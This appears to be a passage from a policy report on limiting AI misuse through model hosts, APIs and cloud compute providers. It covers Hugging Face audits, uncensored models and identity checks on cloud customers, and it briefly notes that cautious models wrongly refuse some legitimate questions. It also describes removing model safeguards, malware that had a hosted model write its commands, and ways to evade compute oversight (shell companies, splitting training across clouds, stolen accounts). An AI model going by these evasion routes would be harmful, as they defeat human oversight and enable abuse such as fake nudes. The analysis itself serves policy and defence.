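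Processors have also applied their rules inconsistently. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non Consensual Porn* quotes Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, who called it "a slap in the face" that Stripe banned sex workers while profiting from AI services that exploited their images.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 after its withdrawal

Even the company that publishes a model cannot withdraw it once people have copies. Runway, an AI company, released Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted it from its official Hugging Face page in August 2024. The model's training images came from LAION, a huge collection gathered from the web. Researchers had found child sexual abuse material in that collection in 2023.

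Other users had kept the file and put it back on Hugging Face. In early 2025 Hawkins and colleagues recorded more than 3 million downloads of the model a month. Some of these may have been repeat downloads by the same people, since software may download a model each time someone installs it on a new machine, but the withdrawal had clearly not ended its use. LAION removed the material researchers had found and released its collection again. That could help future models but does not change those already trained on the old version.

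Changing a model's terms has similar limits. In July 2025 Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion models, banned people from using its models to make sexually explicit images. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the site complied by no longer running Stability's newer models or 563 add-ons based on them, but users could still download the add-ons. The change did not affect Stable Diffusion 1.5.

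### Language models that do not refuse

Open-weight language models usually refuse some harmful requests when first released, but other people then publish altered versions that do not. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held the altered models themselves and 8,164 held compressed copies, which can run on less powerful computers. The rest held training data or combinations of models. On average, each original had more than two compressed copies, so deleting an original would often leave copies available.

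An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), counted 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few models account for much of that total, since even the tenth most popular had 2.6 million downloads. The two studies used different methods, so the small difference between their counts is weak evidence of growth. But the earlier study also recorded when each model appeared, and found that new ones became far more common between April 2023 and March 2025.

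Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of these altered models as not suitable for all audiences. The label warns visitors but leaves the file available. Deleting every altered model would be hard to justify, because people also use them for fiction, security research and questions that cautious models wrongly refuse. Download counts do not show how many people wanted the models for crime.

### Models that the host runs

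Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, small web apps that let visitors use a model in their browser. There were 1.5 million of them in July 2026, when Bouchaud and Semenzin published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the campaign group AI Forensics.

Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked what they produced, and none checked the user's request or photograph. The researchers then tested the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman. Seven undressed her in response to a simple, direct request.

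To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. The Spaces did not advertise anything sexual, but 73% of the 1,081 different requests they received in a week were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photograph, and almost 7% concerned minors. The researchers did not record who sent the requests, so a few users may have sent many of them. Some of the photographs may also have been AI-generated.

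Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards, but said that filtering requests or results across the whole site was not technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company what it had tried. Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes into and comes out of a system.

Hugging Face could require a filter on popular Spaces that edit photographs of people, test those Spaces with pictures of an invented person, and switch off any that fail. It could do this even if it is right that no single filter would suit 1.5 million different programs. A free filter for explicit images already exists, and the few Spaces that check the images they produce usually use it.

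OctoML had similar control over Civitai's image generator, which it was running on Amazon's servers in 2023. It could see and refuse requests, which nobody can do for a downloaded model. OctoML's executives said that some of the images it made for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography", according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML added restrictions and later dropped Civitai as a customer, but Civitai found other ways to run its generator.

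Some malware also depends on a hosted model. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described LameHug, malware emailed to government officials. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence hacking group. Most malware carries its commands with it, but LameHug had a model write them. It sent written instructions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, then ran the commands the model returned to collect information about the computer and copy documents.

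If Hugging Face had refused to answer, LameHug would have had no commands to run. Revoking one API key would not have stopped the program, because it carried many. But it sent the same instructions each time, so Hugging Face could easily have recognised and blocked them. The hackers could have moved Qwen to their own server, but computers already infected would still have contacted Hugging Face, just as the bots cut off from McColo kept looking for their old command servers. The hackers would have had to infect those computers again or find another way to update the program.

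### What European law requires of hosts

The European Union's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve people in the EU, wherever the company is based. A host is not liable for illegal material that users store with it if it does not know about the material, or if it removes the material promptly after finding out. Hosts must give people an easy way to report illegal content. A report that makes the illegality obvious counts as knowledge, so a host that ignores it risks becoming liable. A host that removes something must normally tell the uploader why.

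Platforms that make users' material public must also let users appeal removals and, after a warning, temporarily suspend those who frequently post obviously illegal content. Businesses with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are largely exempt from these extra duties. Hugging Face is too big to qualify, since Transformer reported that its annual revenue was running at $100 million. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, which at that rate would be $6 million.

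The Act does not require hosts to search everything they store. It works best when someone reports a particular file, and Hugging Face has mostly acted in response to such reports. It is less suited to finding thousands of models with misleading names.

It can also be unclear whether a model is illegal. A LoRA is a file of numbers that could produce either a portrait or a fake nude, so a host can't judge it just by opening it, as it could an abusive image. Gorwa and Veale (2023) identify content inside models as one reason models are hard to moderate. European rules on fake sexual images mainly target people who make and share them. A host that receives a detailed complaint about a model of a real woman could therefore still doubt that it has to remove the model.

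A newer ban, which was due to apply from 2 December 2026, may settle some of these cases. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering AI systems designed to make sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. A missing safeguard is easier to prove than an uploader's intentions, especially for a Space whose code anyone can read. But the ban targets developers and users, so Hugging Face's own responsibility for a Space may still be disputed.

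### How long API restrictions last

Open-weight models also limit how long an API provider's refusals can hold abusers back, because abusers can switch to a downloaded model once it can do what the provider refuses to help with. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models, which people can use only through their developers or approved partners.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open-weight language models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, using a broader measure, it put the average gap at about three months. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability, an abuser who cannot get past its safeguards would have to wait about three months or a year, depending on the estimate, for an open-weight model with the same ability.

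The average gap between open-weight and closed models can differ from the gap in any particular ability. Developers may tune open-weight models to do well on common tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is for harder work. Distillation could narrow the real gap by letting a lab copy abilities it has not developed itself.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, with filters and a waiting list. Stable Diffusion became available to download that August, and since then people have been able to generate images on their own computers without a provider's permission. Stricter rules at OpenAI can still stop people from abusing its own tools, but they don't affect images made with downloaded models.

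A delay of a few months can be more valuable in computer security, where defenders can use the time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model. This is the best argument for giving vetted defenders early access, since a delay does less good if nobody uses it to prepare.

Many abusers will have to wait longer than these estimates suggest, because the strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a single high-end home graphics card catch up with the leading models within about a year. Until then, most people who want to use the strongest open-weight models must rent computers or pay a host to run them. Cloud and hosting companies can therefore still cut off abusers in the months after a model becomes public.

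## Rented computing power: identity checks on cloud customers

A cloud company that rents out chips usually doesn't know what its customers are running and may not know who they are, which makes it hard to turn abusers away.

Researchers have proposed that clouds verify the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a leading AI model. These checks could give governments some control over large AI labs, which need so many chips that few suppliers can serve them. The checks would do little about scams, hacking or fake nudes, which take so little computing that a threshold low enough to cover the people behind them would cover almost every other customer too.

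### The proposal

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious ones. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the American government put a similar duty on cloud providers. It would apply only to customers whose total use of computing power approached the amount needed to train the leading models of the time. One of these, GPT-4, cost an estimated $50 million to train.

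The cloud provider would check such a customer's registration documents, its directors and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would ask what the chips were for and watch for use that did not fit the answer. It would also report high-risk customers, such as those with unclear funding or close ties to a country of concern, to the government, which could order the provider to stop serving them.

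Egan and Heim were partly responding to a gap in American export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting them. They opposed a complete ban on renting to China because they thought it would take business from American cloud providers and encourage China to rely on its own technology. They preferred supervised renting, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

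*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to enforcing AI rules in general. Cloud providers would protect customers' models from theft, record how much computing each customer used, verify what developers told regulators, and cut off those who broke the rules. They might also withhold access to chips until a developer proved it had notified the government of a large training run. Much of this would need new legislation.

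### What a cloud can see

Cloud providers already collect a lot of information to bill customers and keep their machines working. The table summarises what Heim and colleagues think providers could learn from it.

| Information | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
| Type and number of chips, and hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
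| Power use and traffic between computers | Whether the chips are probably training a large model | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, in more detail | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently |
| Code and data | Which model is running and what it is for | Clouds do not normally look at these |

Training a leading model leaves a distinctive pattern. Tens of thousands of chips stay steadily busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data with each other but little with the internet. A model that answers customers' questions, by contrast, has to communicate with the outside world.

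Software can learn to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues review, it identified which of ten types of AI model a job used with 95% accuracy. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial cloud. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a cloud screened 1,000 large jobs, ten of which it had to report, and misjudged 5% of the others, it would wrongly flag about 50. It would therefore need to ask customers to explain flagged jobs before reporting them.

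A cloud provider cannot tell from power use whether a model is writing phishing emails or customer-service replies. It could find out by reading the customer's data, but its contracts normally forbid this. Newer chips can hide code and data from the provider while proving a particular fact about them, such as whether the customer ran a safety test. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use. For now, a provider can close a customer's account but cannot block a particular model from running on rented chips.

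### What a threshold would catch

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Suppose a modern AI chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the number of chip-days (one chip running for one day) is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million

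That is about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 chips over the same period, or 5.4 million chip-days, which implies that each chip does about half as much useful work. On either estimate, few companies could supply the chips, and they would know about the order well in advance. Egan and Heim note that customers negotiate deals this large with a sales team.

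Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a little more training, takes far less. Training requires about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Two of these produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to correct it. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes:

6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

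One chip could do this in about three hours. A customer could repeat the job almost 24 million times before reaching 10^26 operations.

Running a model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. The Chinese dating-app network that Anthropic banned used Claude to write 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Suppose it had instead rented chips to run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, reading and writing 1,000 tokens per message. The table compares this with the other two jobs, assuming a chip rents for $2 an hour.

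| Job | Operations | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the smaller model | 4.2 × 10^18 | 3 hours | $6 |
| Writing the dating-app messages | 3.3 × 10^20 | 10 days | $460 |
| Training a model at Biden's threshold | 10^26 | 2.9 million days | $139 million |

Chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, seven chips could have generated all the messages in two weeks.

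A high threshold can therefore catch the training of leading models but not most misuse. Egan and Heim accept this limit, noting that some less advanced models already raise concerns about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. They leave these concerns to other safeguards. A threshold low enough to catch the fine-tuning job would also cover anyone who rented one chip for an afternoon.

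A fixed threshold would also gradually miss models it was meant to catch, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. Egan and Heim want the government to review the threshold regularly.

### American rules since 2021

The first American plan for identity checks on cloud customers was aimed at hackers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order added a duty for providers to report foreigners who used their services to train large AI models.

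In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that combined the two, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. The rule would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run identity-checking programmes, according to BIS, the department's export-control bureau. It would also have let Commerce restrict access by certain foreign people or whole countries, the National Law Review reported.

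The duty to report AI training depended on what the cloud provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge included awareness of a high probability of such training. Regulators could infer that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have escaped the duty by ignoring obvious signs.

Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, the basis for the reports on AI training. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, the basis for the identity checks, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

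Congress has separately considered Chinese companies' renting of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export-control law to cover using chips remotely as well as shipping them. The House passed a version in September 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress, and supporters reintroduced it in 2025. A different bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, objecting to China "simply renting what they can't buy".

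In November 2026 Commerce used its existing powers to issue a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

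The new rule controls the chips instead of regulating clouds directly. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

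The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' peak speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a rating of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. At the speed assumed above, 760 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule can therefore affect much smaller projects than Biden's threshold would have, but a Chinese hacker who rents one chip is still far below the rule's threshold.

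To comply with the rule, a data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers, although the rule does not prescribe an identity check. Morrison Foerster advises operators to review how they investigate customers.

The European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on developers and does not require cloud providers to verify who is training a model. Since August 2025, it has required developers to notify the European Commission if they train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold.

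### Ways around the checks

A customer that a cloud provider would refuse could rent chips through a shell company. The sanctioned hosting company Stark Industries, for example, reappeared under a Dutch firm that called itself a recruitment agency. Checking a company's beneficial owners is meant to prevent this, and Egan and Heim hoped that a new American ownership register would help. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the register. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI can now make convincing fake identity documents.

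These tricks are harder to use for a $139 million order, because a cloud or a government can spend weeks investigating a customer of that size. A cloud that checks millions of small customers has to rely mostly on software. Attackers could still get past its checks with stolen accounts, as Storm-2139 did with the keys of Microsoft's verified customers.

A developer might also split a project among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough computing use to report. It could do this without linking the data centres, by training the model partly on one cloud, saving it and continuing on another. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above what the current generation needs, a developer would need more than ten clouds to train a next-generation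 model while staying below the threshold on each.

That argument does not apply to smaller improvements. A developer that needed only twice the threshold could split the work across three clouds and stay below it on each. Heim and colleagues therefore want clouds to record how fast a customer is computing as well as how much it computes in total, because a customer with 30,000 chips is worth investigating even if it leaves after a month. Clouds could also compare customer lists, though competition law may restrict this. The November 2026 rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, but a company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unrelated clouds might still stay below the rule's threshold.

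Small GPU marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where owners rent out their spare machines, are a minor problem for rules on frontier training because few could offer tens of thousands of closely connected chips. But they would matter a great deal if a government tried to use identity checks against ordinary misuse. An abuser who needs one chip for three hours could choose any marketplace with weak checks, much as MaxiDed's merchants could choose from hundreds of ordinary hosts.

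Foreign clouds are a more serious problem for frontier training, because a lab that American clouds refuse could go to a country with no checks. Heim and colleagues suggest allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that supervise their clouds. The November 2026 rule uses the same leverage in a narrower way, because it applies to American-controlled chips anywhere. The rule has less effect on a Chinese cloud that uses Chinese chips, and American leverage will shrink if those chips improve.

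Some developers own their data centres, so they do not need a cloud. Google, for example, is both a cloud company and an AI developer, so it would be checking itself. Microsoft and Amazon have large financial interests in AI companies that use their clouds. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and whistleblower protections for these cases. No similar solution exists for someone who runs a small model on a home graphics card.

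### Evidence from banks

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce this duty until 1985 and that few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 that year, reports rose sharply.

Customers changed their behaviour too. Banks had to report anyone who moved more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so some people split their money across several days or accounts. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime. A threshold for identity checks on cloud customers would tempt people to do the same, as the 200-sale threshold for marketplace sellers does.

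This history is good evidence that banks comply when they expect to be fined, but it doesn't show that their checks reduced crime. Shell companies were still obstructing American investigators decades after the reporting rules began.

The cost is clearer. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide fighting financial crime in 2022, though those figures include much more than identity checks.

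Checking frontier developers would cost far less than checking ordinary cloud customers because there are so few of them. If 50 customers crossed the threshold and each investigation cost $100,000, the total would be $5 million, a small fraction of the cost of one training run. Checking 10 million ordinary customers at $5 each would cost $50 million, and some honest customers would leave rather than hand over their documents.

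### Privacy and competition

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and foreign customers have particular reasons to worry about American surveillance. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the American government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. European judges have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. A duty to report European cloud customers to Washington could lead to a similar dispute.

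Proponents reply that their scheme would affect a few large companies, not private individuals, and would rely mostly on billing records that cloud providers already keep. Providers would not have to read anyone's code or data, and could report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds for suspicion. American providers could reassure allies by reporting a foreign customer to that customer's own government.

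This is a good defence of a high threshold but not of the broader checks that Trump ordered in 2021, which would cover a foreign student renting one server. Heim and colleagues report that critics expected those checks to harm privacy and American competitiveness without stopping hackers. The checks might still help police trace a server to the person who rented it, unless that person used a false identity. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all customers and thorough ones for those above the threshold.

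Critics object that the rules could strengthen dominant companies, because large clouds can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. Proponents answer that only clouds big enough to train a leading model would have to make the thorough checks, and that governments could help by setting common standards and supporting free software. The November 2026 rule weakens that answer, because a data centre needs only about 760 H100s to reach the rule's threshold.

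If cloud companies share information to catch projects split across providers, one that develops its own AI could learn how many chips its rivals are renting elsewhere and guess when they plan to release a new model. Existing encryption methods let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A regulator could also compare the records itself, so no cloud company would see another's customers.
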